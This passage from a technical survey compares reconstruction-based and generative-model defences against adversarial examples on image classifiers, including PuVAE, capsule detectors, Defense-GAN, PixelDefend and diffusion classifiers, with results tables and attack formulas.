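3. Keep the candidate with the smallest root-mean-square distance from the input.
4. Give that candidate to the classifier.

The training loss is a weighted sum of the reconstruction error, the usual Kullback-Leibler term and a classification loss, which penalises outputs that a separately trained classifier doesn't assign to the given class. Hwang and colleagues set the three weights to 0.01, 0.1 and 10. When the reconstruction term outweighed the Kullback-Leibler term, some outputs looked strange. With the chosen weights, the decoder generates a typical member of the requested class even if the input belongs to another class.

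Choosing the closest candidate amounts to choosing a label. Training encourages PuVAE to generate candidates that any reasonable classifier would assign to the class they were conditioned on, so the protected classifier should usually assign the same label. PuVAE is therefore nearly a classifier itself, since it compares the input with one template per class, each generated from that input.

The table compares its accuracy in 2019 with that of Defense-GAN, which searches for a suitable latent code at test time. The three FGSM attacks used a perturbation size of 0.3 on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and 0.06 on CIFAR-10.

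| Attack | MNIST, PuVAE | MNIST, Defense-GAN | Fashion-MNIST, PuVAE | Fashion-MNIST, Defense-GAN | CIFAR-10, PuVAE | CIFAR-10, Defense-GAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 81.3% | 85.3% | 59.2% | 56.7% | 33.7% | 29.7% |
| Iterative FGSM | 92.3% | 87.4% | 72.5% | 65.1% | 35.5% | 33.7% |
| FGSM after a random step | 82.7% | 89.0% | 45.1% | 59.5% | 33.8% | 36.7% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 90.8% | 90.0% | 80.6% | 68.6% | 36.4% | 38.1% |

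Neither method is clearly more accurate, but PuVAE is about 130 times as fast. It purified 128 MNIST images in 0.11 seconds, while Defense-GAN took 14.8 seconds. When Hwang and colleagues limited both to one second, Defense-GAN's MNIST accuracy fell to between 69% and 74%. PuVAE's speed advantage would shrink with more classes, because PuVAE has to encode and decode the image once per class.

On CIFAR-10, PuVAE's accuracy stayed between 33.7% and 36.4% whatever the attack, while the undefended classifier labelled 82.1% of clean images correctly. If the perturbations were causing most of the errors, accuracy should vary more between attacks, so the reconstructions themselves are probably the main cause. Measuring PuVAE's accuracy on clean images would confirm this or rule it out, but Hwang and colleagues report clean accuracy only for the classifier alone.

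All the attacks targeted the classifier without PuVAE. The comparison with MagNet, which PuVAE beat on every MNIST attack, was also unfair because Hwang and colleagues used only MagNet's reformer, without its detectors. The reformer alone scored 18.8% on Carlini-Wagner examples for one classifier, whereas Meng and Chen had reported 99.5% for the complete system.

### Rebuilding an image from the winning capsule

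A detector needs to check only the class that the classifier predicted. Qin, Frosst and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting and Diagnosing Adversarial Images with Class-Conditional Capsule Reconstructions*, built such a check into the classifier. They used a capsule network, whose last layer has a short vector, or capsule, for each class. The vector's length measures the evidence for the class, and its direction describes the object's appearance, including its pose. A small reconstruction network turns these vectors back into an image.

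Before reconstruction, the system sets every capsule except the winner to zero. The reconstruction network therefore has to build the image as a member of the predicted class. The detector rejects the input if

‖r(v_f(x)) − x‖₂ > θ

where v_f(x) is the winning capsule and r is the reconstruction network. Qin and colleagues set θ so that the detector would reject 5% of natural validation images, ten times the share that Hsu and colleagues allowed. An earlier paper on the method, *DARCCC* (2018), shows why the test can work: for clean images, mostly only the correct class's capsule gives a sensible reconstruction. For FGSM examples, neither the predicted class nor the true class does.

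Qin and colleagues also built two convolutional networks with the same number of parameters to separate the effect of capsules from that of the class label. One divides its second-to-last layer into a group of units for each class and reconstructs the image from the winning group. The other reconstructs the image from the whole layer, without using the label.

Their standard attacks had full access to the classifier but ignored the detector. They then designed an adaptive attack, the reconstructive attack, which makes two updates at each iteration:

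δ ← clip(δ + cβ · sign(∇L(f(x + δ), y)))

δ ← clip(δ − c(1 − β) · sign(∇‖r(v_f(x+δ)) − (x + δ)‖₂))

The upper update raises the classifier's loss L, and the lower one reduces the reconstruction error for the class the network currently predicts. The step size is c, and clipping keeps δ within the permitted size. The attackers tuned β, which sets the balance between the two goals, separately for each model and dataset.

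The table gives the undetected rate for untargeted attacks, which is the percentage of all attacked images that both fool the classifier and pass the detector. The standard figures for Fashion-MNIST and for SVHN, a set of colour photographs of house numbers, come from an appendix by Qin and colleagues. The L∞ limit for PGD was 0.3 on MNIST and 0.1 on the other two datasets.

| Dataset and model | PGD | Carlini-Wagner | Reconstructive PGD |
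|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, capsules | 0% | 19% | 37.9% |
| MNIST, convolutional with label | 0% | 28% | 87.7% |
| MNIST, convolutional without label | 0% | 63% | 70.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST, capsules | 51% | 68% | 75.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST, convolutional with label | 24% | 72% | 86.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST, convolutional without label | 34% | 87% | 90.0% |
| SVHN, capsules | 68% | 94% | 97.5% |
| SVHN, convolutional with label | 89% | 90% | 99.5% |
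| SVHN, convolutional without label | 92% | 95% | 99.9% |

On MNIST, the detector caught every adversarial example made by PGD attacks that weren't designed to evade it. On SVHN, it worked poorly even against some attacks of this kind. Qin and colleagues attribute this to the L2 distance, which reflects visual similarity less well in larger colour images.

The evidence that the label itself helps is mixed. Qin and colleagues conclude that it does, and results from the two convolutional networks mostly support this. But under the untargeted reconstructive attack on MNIST, the network that used the label did worse, with an undetected rate of 87.7% against 70.5% for the other network. Their CIFAR-10 test supports the conclusion more clearly, since a capsule network that reconstructed images from the winning capsule alone detected more attacks than one that used all the capsules.

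Conditioning on a class also makes backgrounds hard to reconstruct, because the network has to reproduce the whole image from a description of one object. This is not a problem for digits on a black background, but Qin and colleagues call the approach "misguided" for ImageNet photographs, which contain much besides the labelled object.

### Attacks that change what people see

Many of the examples that passed the capsule detector on SVHN looked like the attacker's target class. An attacker who tries to make the network classify a 5 as a 0, with a low reconstruction error for 0, may turn the image into a 0. Qin and colleagues argue that such an image is no longer adversarial and that a detector should accept it. If so, the undetected rates above overstate the failures. The argument depends on how often this happens, which the 2019 paper shows only through example images.

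Qin, Frosst and colleagues (2020), in *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks*, tested it with human judges. They first strengthened the defence by giving the network extra capsules for the background and adding two new detectors. One rejects an image if another class's capsule reconstructs it better than the winning class's capsule does. PuVAE makes the same comparison, but uses it to repair images rather than reject them. The other detector classifies the reconstruction and rejects the image if the label changes. Training includes a loss that encourages the label to stay the same. Without that loss, this detector rejected 33.5% of clean CIFAR-10 images.

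On CIFAR-10, at a 5% false alarm rate and a perturbation size of 8/255, 4.6% of Carlini-Wagner attacks and 28.9% of adaptive attacks went undetected. Two earlier detectors that didn't use reconstruction missed about 98% of adaptive attacks. The 28.9% figure is low largely because the adaptive attack made the classifier predict the target class in only 46.8% of cases. About six in ten of those successful attacks went undetected.

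For the human study, Qin and colleagues collected five labels for each of 1,500 SVHN images and counted the images on which all five people agreed. The size limit for the attacks was 16/255. People saw the target class in 69.7% of the undetected examples made on a substitute network, compared with 14.3% for similar attacks on an ordinary convolutional network. The effect was weaker when attackers had the defence's own parameters, and on CIFAR-10 the altered images did not reliably resemble the target. A few strokes can change one digit into another, but turning a truck into a bird takes a larger change.

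Capsule networks lost their advantage under a stronger attack. They combine the votes of lower-level capsules through a repeated weighting step called routing. Gu, Wu and Tresp (2021), in *Effective and Efficient Vote Attack on Capsule Networks*, bypassed routing and attacked the votes directly. On Fashion-MNIST, combining this with the reconstructive attack raised the capsule network's undetected rate from 78.2% to 86.1%. The convolutional network that used the label had a rate of 81.2% under the reconstructive attack alone. Gu and colleagues suggest that routing had made the gradients less useful to attackers, which would mean that some of the earlier resistance came from poorly directed attacks.

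### The AC-GAN detector

*Anomaly Detection of Adversarial Examples using Class-conditional Generative Adversarial Networks* (Wang, Miller and Kesidis, 2022) tests two ways of checking a predicted class in the same system, one with reconstruction and one without. The system uses an auxiliary classifier GAN (AC-GAN), whose generator takes a code z and a class c. The discriminator estimates both the probability D(x) that an image x is real and the probability p_D(c|x) that it belongs to each class c.

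If the protected classifier assigns the label ĉ to an image x, the detector can compute three statistics:

- D(x), which should be low for an unnatural image;
- p_D(ĉ|x), which should be low if the label doesn't fit;
- the smallest value of ‖x − G(z, ĉ)‖² that a search over z can find, which should be high for an adversarial example.

Wang and colleagues built one detector from the discriminator's outputs, log D(x) + log p_D(ĉ|x), another from the generator's reconstruction error, and a third that fits a Gaussian distribution to all three statistics. They tested the detectors with FGSM and two versions of the Carlini-Wagner attack, none of them adapted to the defence. They measured the area under the detection curve for false-alarm rates up to 20%. Dividing this area by 0.2 gives the average detection rate over that range, which would be 10% for random guessing. The table shows the range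 across the three attacks and the results for f-AnoGAN, an earlier GAN-based detector that uses no class labels.

| Detector | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error only | 76–81% | 9–13% |
| Discriminator only | 93–99% | 91–95% |
| All three statistics | 95–98% | 81–91% |
| f-AnoGAN | 44–50% | 28–29% |

On CIFAR-10, class-conditional reconstruction did no better than guessing, and adding it to the discriminator made the results worse. The generator couldn't reproduce even clean images accurately, so a high error was not evidence of an attack. The reconstruction statistic also takes 12.9 seconds to compute for each CIFAR-10 image, compared with 0.002 seconds for the discriminator. On Tiny ImageNet, Wang and colleagues used only the discriminator, which averaged between 75% and 79%, better than the four other methods they tested.

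The successful detector in effect uses the discriminator as a second classifier, with p_D(ĉ|x) as the probability it assigns to the first classifier's label. The detector never rebuilds the image, so it is not a projector. An attack made on one network often has less effect on another, so disagreement between the two is a useful sign of an attack even if neither models the data manifold well. Wang and colleagues don't report the two discriminator outputs separately, so we can't tell how much of the detector's success comes from this disagreement.

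They also used the discriminator to correct the labels of detected adversarial examples, taking its most probable class other than ĉ. This gave the right label for 83% to 84% of them on CIFAR-10, compared with 33% to 38% for Defense-GAN. On MNIST, Defense-GAN did better, at about 93% compared with 88% to 90% for the discriminator. An auto-encoder that took no class label beat both on each dataset, with 86% to 88% on CIFAR-10 and 96% to 97% on MNIST. Wang and colleagues had trained it to remove random noise from images, using a discriminator to keep the outputs realistic. Its reconstruction error on attacked CIFAR-10 images was about a tenth of Defense-GAN's, so accurate reconstruction seems to have mattered more here than knowing the class.

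For a white-box test, they attacked the classifier and discriminator together on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, with the threshold set to reject 14% of natural ones. The attack could defeat both on every image if the perturbation was large enough, but it needed larger perturbations and more steps than an attack on the classifier alone. The printed objective is

minimise f(x + δ) + α(D(x + δ) + p_D(t|x + δ))

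where f is the Carlini-Wagner loss and t is the target class. The sign of the second part is wrong, since lowering D and p_D makes detection more likely. The attack did get past the detector, so this is probably a misprint, but an attack that really minimised this expression would make the detector look stronger than it is.

### Measuring fit with a diffusion model

The most active line of work on class-conditional reconstruction now uses diffusion models. A diffusion model is a network trained to predict the noise in images at many noise levels. A class-conditional diffusion model also takes a label as input. To classify an image x, the procedure adds random noise ε to get x_t, uses the network to predict ε under each candidate label, and picks the label with the smallest average error.

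This is the same test of fit in another form. If x_t = √α_t · x + σ_t · ε, where α_t and σ_t set the proportions of image and noise, then each noise prediction ε̂ implies an estimate x̂ of the clean image. Its error is

‖x̂ − x‖ = (σ_t/√α_t) · ‖ε̂ − ε‖

so at any noise level, the label with the smallest noise error also gives the closest reconstruction. Unlike PuVAE, the method doesn't pass the reconstruction to a separate classifier.

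Chen, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model*, tested this idea as a defence. They turned the weighted average error e_y for each class y into a probability:

p(y|x) = exp(−e_y) / Σ_c exp(−e_c)

If the errors for two classes are 10 and 12, the class with the lower error is about 7.4 times as probable. On 512 CIFAR-10 images, this classifier had a clean accuracy of 93.6%. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 77.0% for perturbations of L2 size 0.5 and 35.9% for those of L∞ size 8/255.

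Chen and colleagues attribute the weakness to an imperfect diffusion model. They show mathematically that an ideal model would favour the class whose real examples lie closest to the input, and they calculate that it would be 100% robust at both sizes. However, the calculation includes the test images among the ideal model's examples. A slightly altered image is closest to its own original, so the result is little evidence of robustness on images the model has never seen.

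To improve the real model, the defence first adjusts each pixel by up to 8/255 to reduce the denoising error computed without a label. With this step, robust accuracy rose to 75.7% for L∞ perturbations and 82.0% for L2, while clean accuracy fell to 89.9%. The adjustment is itself a projection, and it accounts for much of the gain. An ordinary classifier given the adjusted images reached 71.7% and 75.0% under the same attacks, so testing every class added 4 points for L∞ and 7 for L2.

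The attack that gave 75.7% accuracy calculated gradients as if the adjustment left the image unchanged, because the exact calculation needs too much memory. Chen and colleagues could run the exact version only with one adjustment step instead of five. In that setting, the exact version reduced accuracy to 69.5% and the approximation reduced it to 69.9%, which suggests that the approximation is adequate at least for one step.

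The main practical obstacle is the amount of computation. With K classes and T noise levels, the basic method runs the network K × T times per image. Chen and colleagues reduced this to T by changing the last layer to predict the noise for every class at once, which required training the modified network. According to *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026), the computation needed to evaluate every class still limits the deployment of diffusion classifiers and their full evaluation on ImageNet.

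Recent work also uses the method for purposes other than defence. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) applies it to the problem of classifiers' reliance on misleading cues, and *Conditional Diffusion Models are Medical Image Classifiers that Provide Explainability and Uncertainty* (2025) applies it to medical images. The survey *Representation Learning in Diffusion and Flow-based Model* (2026) describes a variant that weights the denoising errors with a soft mask to focus on the object of interest, which would address the difficulty with backgrounds that Qin and colleagues raised.

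Trying every class avoids relying on the classifier's own label for purification. *NADD* (2026), which presents a diffusion-based purifier, warns that this label may already be wrong when purification starts. If the classifier mistakes an adversarial 4 for a 9, a detector that rebuilds the image as a 9 can use the poor fit to flag the attack, but a purifier that does the same gives the attacker the intended result. *NADD* therefore replaces the class label with a condition on distance. The purified image must be far enough from the input to avoid reproducing the perturbation, but close enough to keep the features that identify its class.

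## Finding the projection by search at test time

An auto-encoder finds an image's latent code with one pass through its encoder. A plain GAN has no encoder, but it can still serve as a projector if the defender searches for a code each time an image arrives. The search starts from a random code and repeatedly takes a gradient step that lowers the reconstruction error:

z_{t+1} = z_t − η · ∇_z ‖G(z_t) − x‖₂²

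The generator's weights stay fixed, and η is the step size. By the chain rule, the gradient is 2Jᵀ(G(z) − x), where J is the matrix of derivatives of the generator's output with respect to the code. Multiplying by Jᵀ removes any part of the difference G(z) − x that a small change to the code couldn't produce. The part of a perturbation that points away from the generator's surface therefore doesn't affect the search, but the part that runs along the surface does, as it would in an ideal projection.

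The search stops making progress wherever the remaining difference is perpendicular to the surface, which is true at the nearest point but also at others. If the surface were a spiral, for example, the search could stop at the closest point on any arm, depending on its random start.

### Defense-GAN: steps and restarts

Samangouei and colleagues deal with this in Defense-GAN by running the search from R random codes and taking L gradient steps from each. The classifier then receives the generated image closest to the input. They trained the GAN on clean images without labels. The classifier can learn from the original images or from the GAN's reconstructions of them.

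They argue theoretically that, under ideal training, the lowest possible reconstruction error for a real image tends to zero, so purification shouldn't harm clean images. This argument applies to the best code, which the search may not find. They state as a hypothesis that the search also removes perturbations.

The number of restarts matters a great deal. These 2018 figures are for L = 100 and a classifier trained on reconstructions. The attack is FGSM with perturbation size 0.3, computed on a substitute classifier.

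| Restarts R | MNIST, clean | MNIST, attacked | Fashion-MNIST, clean | Fashion-MNIST, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.4% | 53.3% | 84.3% | 35.0% |
| 2 | 86.2% | 67.2% | 89.9% | 40.5% |
| 5 | 95.2% | 82.0% | 92.6% | 45.2% |
| 10 | 98.1% | 89.6% | 91.0% | 48.1% |
| 20 | 99.7% | 94.6% | – | – |

With a single start, the defence misclassifies almost three in ten clean MNIST digits. If every start had the same independent chance of failing, it would misclassify 9% with two starts and 0.2% with five. The actual figures are 14% and 5%, so the search must fail much more often on some digits than on others.

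More steps always helped on clean images, but not under attack. With R = 10, the results were:

| Steps L | MNIST, clean | MNIST, attacked | Fashion-MNIST, clean | Fashion-MNIST, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 92.7% | 79.6% | 80.4% | 40.4% |
| 100 | 97.3% | 89.5% | 91.0% | 48.1% |
| 400 | 98.7% | 93.3% | 94.9% | 51.3% |
| 800 | 99.3% | 93.2% | 95.9% | 55.2% |
| 1,600 | 99.6% | 90.8% | 96.4% | 53.4% |

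On MNIST, accuracy under attack peaked at 400 steps and was 2.5 points lower at 1,600. Samangouei and colleagues attribute the drop to long searches beginning to reproduce parts of the perturbation, since the search tries to match the attacked image and not the clean one. The evidence from Fashion-MNIST is weaker, because the drop after 800 steps is smaller than the reported margin of error and a classifier trained on original images did best at 1,600 steps.

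This makes L awkward to choose. A longer search will always look better on clean validation images, but the best L under attack depends on an attack the defender hasn't seen. Samangouei and colleagues acknowledge that L and R may be hard to tune for this reason.

Adding restarts also seems to be a better use of computing time than adding steps, because restarts can run in parallel. Going from 10 to 20 restarts at L = 100 raised the average reconstruction time from 0.34 to 0.41 seconds and accuracy under attack from 89.6% to 94.6%. Doubling the steps instead took 0.68 seconds and gave an accuracy of 92.1%.

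### Defense-GAN's accuracy and detection results

Samangouei and colleagues tested Defense-GAN with L = 200 and R = 10 on eight combinations of classifier and substitute. On MNIST, FGSM of size 0.3 left the undefended classifiers with 21% to 81% accuracy, and Defense-GAN raised this to between 88% and 94%. Their version of MagNet reached 46% to 76%. Accuracy with adversarial training ranged from 11% to 98%, depending mostly on the classifier.

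On Fashion-MNIST, where perturbations of this size obscure the clothing, Defense-GAN's accuracy was only 37% to 59%, compared with 21% to 51% without a defence. With 400 steps, accuracy on Fashion-MNIST fell from 88.4% at perturbation size 0.1 to 51.3% at 0.3, while on MNIST it fell only from 98.6% to 93.1%.

The white-box results look even better, which is a bad sign. One MNIST classifier kept 98.8% accuracy under white-box FGSM, but only 91% to 93% when FGSM was computed on a substitute model. An attacker with full knowledge could also run the substitute attack, so the white-box attack must have perturbed the images in poorly chosen directions.

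Samangouei and colleagues argued that gradient attacks would be difficult because the attacker has to backpropagate through all L steps of the search. That makes an attack take more computation but doesn't make it impossible, and Yang and colleagues list Defense-GAN among the purifiers that later attacks broke.

Defense-GAN can also reject an image if its squared reconstruction error exceeds a threshold. Samangouei and colleagues tested this on every MNIST and Fashion-MNIST test image and its FGSM version, plotting the share of attacks caught against the share of clean images wrongly flagged. Detection improved with more steps and especially with more restarts. This makes sense because a clean image whose search ends at a poor local minimum has a large error and looks like an attack. As with MagNet's reconstruction detector, small perturbations were hard to detect without many false alarms.

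### Invert-and-Classify and its rejection radius

*The Robust Manifold Defense* (Ilyas, Jalal and colleagues, 2017) independently proposed almost the same method, called Invert-and-Classify. Its algorithm uses a single random start and typically more than 2,000 steps. If the search ends at a code z* with ‖G(z*) − x‖₂ ≥ η, where η is a chosen rejection radius, the system rejects the image as unnatural.

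The radius η limits what an attacker can do. If the system accepts both an image and an altered version at distance d from it, then by the triangle inequality their projections are less than 2η + d apart. An attack on accepted images can therefore succeed only if the generator can produce two images this close together that the classifier labels differently.

Ilyas and colleagues searched for such pairs by adjusting two codes at once, making the images closer while increasing the difference between the classifier's outputs. They tested a classifier that labels CelebA faces as male or female. The distance limit was η, which is stricter than the argument requires. Of the pairs found, 93% met this limit, and in 57% of those the classifier gave the two images different labels. Both images in such a pair lie exactly on the generator's surface, so even a perfect projection would leave them unchanged.

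None of these pairs fooled the complete system, because the search returned slightly different codes from the ones that had produced the images. Ilyas and colleagues did not want to rely on this accident, so they retrained the classifier on such pairs, which reduced the share with different labels to 22%. The images in many of the original pairs had features of both sexes, so the classifier's sudden switch between confident answers was at least as much of a problem as the label itself. In a 2019 revision of the paper, Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues (2017) used a search over pairs of codes to reduce Defense-GAN's accuracy to 3%.

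In the 2017 tests, Invert-and-Classify cut accuracy on clean CelebA faces from 97% to 84%. The attacks, all computed on the unprotected classifier, reduced that classifier's accuracy to 1% or less:

| Attack | Accuracy with Invert-and-Classify |
|---|---|
| FGSM, size 0.05 | 82% |
| FGSM, size 0.1 | 80% |
| FGSM, size 0.2 | 73% |
| Carlini-Wagner, L2 | 77% |
| Carlini-Wagner, L∞ | 66% |
| Carlini-Wagner, L0 | 65% |

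The pixel values ran from −1 to 1, so these FGSM sizes are half as large on the usual 0 to 1 scale. Reconstruction alone lowered accuracy by 13 points, more than the further drop from the strongest FGSM attack. With only two classes, 65% is not much better than guessing.

Ilyas and colleagues called the search non-differentiable and therefore hard to attack, but each step is differentiable, and the difficulty comes from the number of steps. They also trained a network to imitate the search and attacked that network, but the resulting examples usually failed against the real system.

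### Searching the weights of an untrained network

Invert-and-Classify needs a good generator, which no one had for ImageNet in 2017, so Ilyas and colleagues used the deep image prior there instead. This is a randomly initialised convolutional network. They fixed the code z at a random value and adjusted the weights φ to minimise ‖G_φ(z) − x‖₂ for the one image x being classified. Because the network is not trained on any other image, its only prior information about natural images comes from its architecture, which reproduces natural structure before it reproduces noise.

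Unlike a trained generator with a short code, which can produce only certain images, this network has enough weights to copy almost any image. Given enough steps, it reproduces the noise as well, so the defence depends entirely on stopping early. Ilyas and colleagues allowed 500 steps for perturbations of size 0.01 and 0.05 and 100 steps for size 0.1, again with pixel values from −1 to 1. They tested the defence in 2017 on 1,000 ImageNet images, using a ResNet-152 classifier and an iterative attack that did not take the defence into account. Without the defence, the classifier labelled 71% of the clean images correctly.

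| Perturbation size | Attacked, no defence | Attacked, with defence | Clean, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5% | 49% | 52% |
| 0.05 | 2% | 40% | 52% |
| 0.1 | 1% | 30% | 35% |

The search also stopped if the mean squared error fell below 0.005, but this threshold couldn't replace the step limit at perturbation size 0.1. The attack shifts nearly every pixel value by the full permitted amount, so the clean image has a mean squared error of about 0.1² = 0.01 relative to the attacked one. To get below 0.005, the network has to reproduce part of the perturbation. At size 0.05, the clean image's error is 0.0025, so the search stops before it has to fit any of the noise.

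A real defender wouldn't know the size of the perturbation, so they couldn't choose between the two limits on search steps. Stopping at 100 steps halves accuracy on clean images, but when the perturbation has size 0.1, a longer search leaves the image adversarial.

### PixelDefend: a likelier image within a fixed distance

All these searches keep the output on a generator's surface and try to bring it close to the input. Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017), in *PixelDefend*, do the reverse, keeping the output close to the input and trying to make it more natural. They solve, approximately,

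maximise p(x*) subject to ‖x* − x‖∞ ≤ ε_defend

The density p comes from PixelCNN, a network that predicts the probability of each pixel value from the pixels before it, row by row. Multiplying these probabilities gives the likelihood of the whole image, which a GAN can't provide.

Song and colleagues first tested whether adversarial examples are unnatural by measuring their likelihood under a PixelCNN trained on clean CIFAR-10 images. They altered images by up to 8/255 with FGSM, iterative FGSM, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner. The altered images had systematically lower likelihoods than clean test images, although the PixelCNN was trained without information about the attacks or the classifier.

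To turn this into a detector, they count the training images that are no likelier than the input. If there are T of these among N training images, the p-value is

p = (T + 1)/(N + 1)

With 50,000 training images, an input that is at least as likely as only 49 of them gets a p-value of 0.001. The p-values of clean test images were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as expected, while those of attacked images clustered near 0. The difference was clearest for FGSM and its iterative version, and less clear for DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner, whose perturbations are smaller.

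This is some of the best early evidence that standard attacks lead away from the data manifold. However, random noise of the same size also lowered the likelihood, and the classifier still labelled 87% of the noisy images correctly, so a low likelihood can't by itself explain why an attack works. Song and colleagues also found that PixelCNN easily detects changes that make an image less likely but not changes that make it more likely, which an attacker who takes the likelihood into account could exploit.

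PixelDefend purifies an image by going through it once, pixel by pixel, and replacing each value with the most probable one within ε_defend of the original, given the values it has already replaced. This greedy search doesn't guarantee the most likely image overall, but it raised the likelihood much more reliably than a standard gradient method. The gradient method usually ended at an image less likely than its starting point, because PixelCNN's likelihood is very uneven.

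The distance limit, ε_defend, keeps every output pixel within ε_attack + ε_defend of the clean image, provided the attacker changes no pixel by more than ε_attack. Too large a limit would turn every input into nearly the same highly probable image. Song and colleagues used 32/255 on Fashion-MNIST and 16/255 on CIFAR-10. An adaptive version does not change images that are already likely, but Song and colleagues set its threshold using knowledge of the possible attacks.

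The 2017 results for a ResNet classifier on CIFAR-10 show the lowest accuracy under any of the attacks, all computed without PixelDefend:

| Defence | Clean | 2/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 7% | 0% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | 85–88% | 71% | 46% | 24% |
| Adversarial training, iterative attack | 87% | 74% | 32% | 6% |
| Adversarial training with FGSM, plus adaptive PixelDefend | 90% | 81% | 70% | 56% |

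The paper's headline claim, an improvement from 32% to 70%, comes from comparing the last two rows at 8/255. PixelDefend alone reached 46%. On Fashion-MNIST, it raised the lowest accuracy from 0% to 83% at 8/255 and to 74% at 25/255, while clean accuracy fell from 93% to 88%.

Song and colleagues also tried to attack the whole system. The attack took about 10 hours for 100 images and failed because the gradients vanished as they passed back through the long chain of pixels. They invited others to try, and Yang and colleagues list PixelDefend among the defences that later attacks defeated.

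### Guiding the search with the discriminator

GAN training produces a discriminator as well as a generator, and Defense-GAN doesn't use it. Santhanam and Grnarova (2018), in *Defending Against Adversarial Attacks by Leveraging an Entire GAN*, add its score to the search. Their method, Cowboy, looks for the code that minimises

‖G(z) − x‖₂² / (2σ²) − log D(G(z))

The first term keeps the output close to the input, and the second favours outputs that the discriminator rates as real. A larger σ gives more weight to realism. At σ = 1, raising the discriminator's output from 0.2 to 0.5 offsets an increase of up to 1.8 in the squared distance.

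Santhanam and Grnarova compared Cowboy with Defense-GAN in 2018, using 5,000 steps for both. Across four datasets and five attacks, Cowboy was 0 to 13 points more accurate. On CIFAR-10, it reached 53% under both FGSM and PGD, while Defense-GAN reached 42% and 47%, respectively. The undefended classifier scored 78% on clean images.

Some of the other results are puzzling. On MNIST, Cowboy reached 81% under PGD but 15% under the basic iterative method, which is nearly the same attack, so the settings must have differed importantly. On Fashion-MNIST, cleaning images from one attack lowered accuracy from 50% to 34%. The GANs for these two datasets were trained for only 2,000 steps, and weak generators probably hurt both methods.

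In theory, the second term can help only where the generator produces unrealistic images that the discriminator has learned to recognise. If a GAN reproduced the data distribution perfectly, the best possible discriminator would output 0.5 everywhere, and the term would be constant. Santhanam and Grnarova's example with two clusters of points shows that a discriminator can also give high scores to regions absent from its training data.

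### The cost of searching and encoder-started search

With L = 200 and R = 10, Defense-GAN takes 2,000 gradient steps per image, each of which needs a forward and a backward pass through the generator. PixelDefend processed 3.6 CIFAR-10 images per second in 2017, even with a fast method for running PixelCNN. One-pass encoders are much faster. Defense-VAE was about 50 times as fast as Defense-GAN, and PuVAE about 130 times as fast.

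Defense-VAE is faster than a search over a GAN's codes, but one drawback is that it is less general, because Li and Ji train it on examples of particular attacks. The search needs no adversarial examples at any stage.

A compromise is to start from an encoder's code and refine it with a few gradient steps. The defence AE-GAN+sr does this to reduce the computation needed for the search. A good starting point can reduce the number of restarts as well as steps, because the search no longer depends on a random code landing near the right solution. *UnGANable* (2022) supports this in a different field, the manipulation of face photographs with GANs, where it finds that starting from an encoder improves both the initial and the final reconstruction.

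The same work exploits a weakness of this approach to protect photographs from manipulation. It alters them so that the encoder outputs a code at or near zero, which gives the search a useless starting point. An attacker could try the same against a purifier, for example by perturbing an image of a 4 so that the encoder gives it the code of a 9. The search would then start near the wrong digit and, without random restarts, might never leave it.

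### Search in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use search at test time, but mostly with diffusion models instead of GANs. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) describes diffusion models as the typical choice for current purifiers in general. The closest descendant of Defense-GAN is *Adversarial Purification by Consistency-aware Latent Space Optimization on Data Manifolds* (2024), which searches the codes of a consistency model. Consistency models are related to diffusion models but can generate an image in one step. Like Defense-GAN, the method searches from several random starting points, but it combines the results by a vote. The paper reports the same problem, that the search fits the adversarial noise when it runs too long.

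Other recent methods adjust the pixels directly, as PixelDefend does. Wesego and Rooshenas (2026), in *TARO*, add noise to the current image at two or more levels and use a diffusion model to denoise each version. Heavy noise gives a smooth estimate u_c that keeps little of the perturbation, and light noise gives a detailed estimate u_f that keeps more of it. Each step then moves the image towards

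u_c + γ(u_f − u_c)

On CIFAR-10, with perturbations of L∞ size 8/255, γ = 1.5 gave 93.1% clean and 87.0% robust accuracy under a PGD attack on the whole system. At γ = 3, clean accuracy was still 91.5%, but robust accuracy fell to 55.8%. As with the number of steps in Defense-GAN, a bad setting is hard to detect from accuracy on clean images.

That PGD attack used a shortcut for the gradient through the search. Wesego and Rooshenas also ran AutoAttack on 128 images, with the gradient computed through every search step. Under this attack, the basic method classified 71.1% of the images correctly, slightly less than the 74.2% for Score-Opt, an older search method. A version with an additional model of adversarial perturbations, trained on attacked images, classified 87.5% correctly.

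They also re-tested CLIPure, which searches in the representation space of the image-and-text model CLIP. The reported robust accuracies of two variants, 91.1% and 88.0%, both fell to 0.0%. The original test had treated each gradient in the search as a constant, which is the software's default, so the attack couldn't account for how changing the input would change the search. In Defense-GAN, the starting code is random and the image affects the result only through those gradients, so the same mistake would leave the attack with no gradient for the image at all.

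The search still slows classification, which Wesego and Rooshenas list among their method's limitations. *Universal Adversarial Purification with DDIM Metric Loss for Stable Diffusion* (2026) purifies images for use with an image generator. It reduces the average computation by ending the search once an image's loss falls below a threshold, so clean images need few steps.

Search has also failed on the related problem of backdoors, where an attacker tampers with a network's training so that a particular patch in an image triggers a wrong answer. In *The Platonic Defense* (2026), the search adjusted the network's internal representation of the image to lower a decoder's reconstruction error. Stronger settings disabled the trigger only by also reducing accuracy on clean images, and the network never classified more than 0.20% of the patched images correctly.

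## How reconstruction quality limits detection and repair

A longer search in Defense-GAN reproduces clean images better, but eventually also reproduces the perturbation. This trade-off occurs in some form in every projector, and for a linear projector it can be written down exactly.

### Detail lost and perturbation kept

Take the PCA projector P = UUᵀ from earlier, which keeps k of n dimensions, and suppose that the data have mean zero. For a clean image x and a perturbation δ, the output differs from the clean image by

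P(x + δ) − x = Pδ − (x − Px)

Pδ lies in the subspace and x − Px is perpendicular to it, so by Pythagoras

‖P(x + δ) − x‖² = ‖x − Px‖² + ‖Pδ‖²

The total error is the natural detail the projector discards plus the part of the perturbation it keeps. With a larger k, the projector discards less detail but keeps more of the perturbation.

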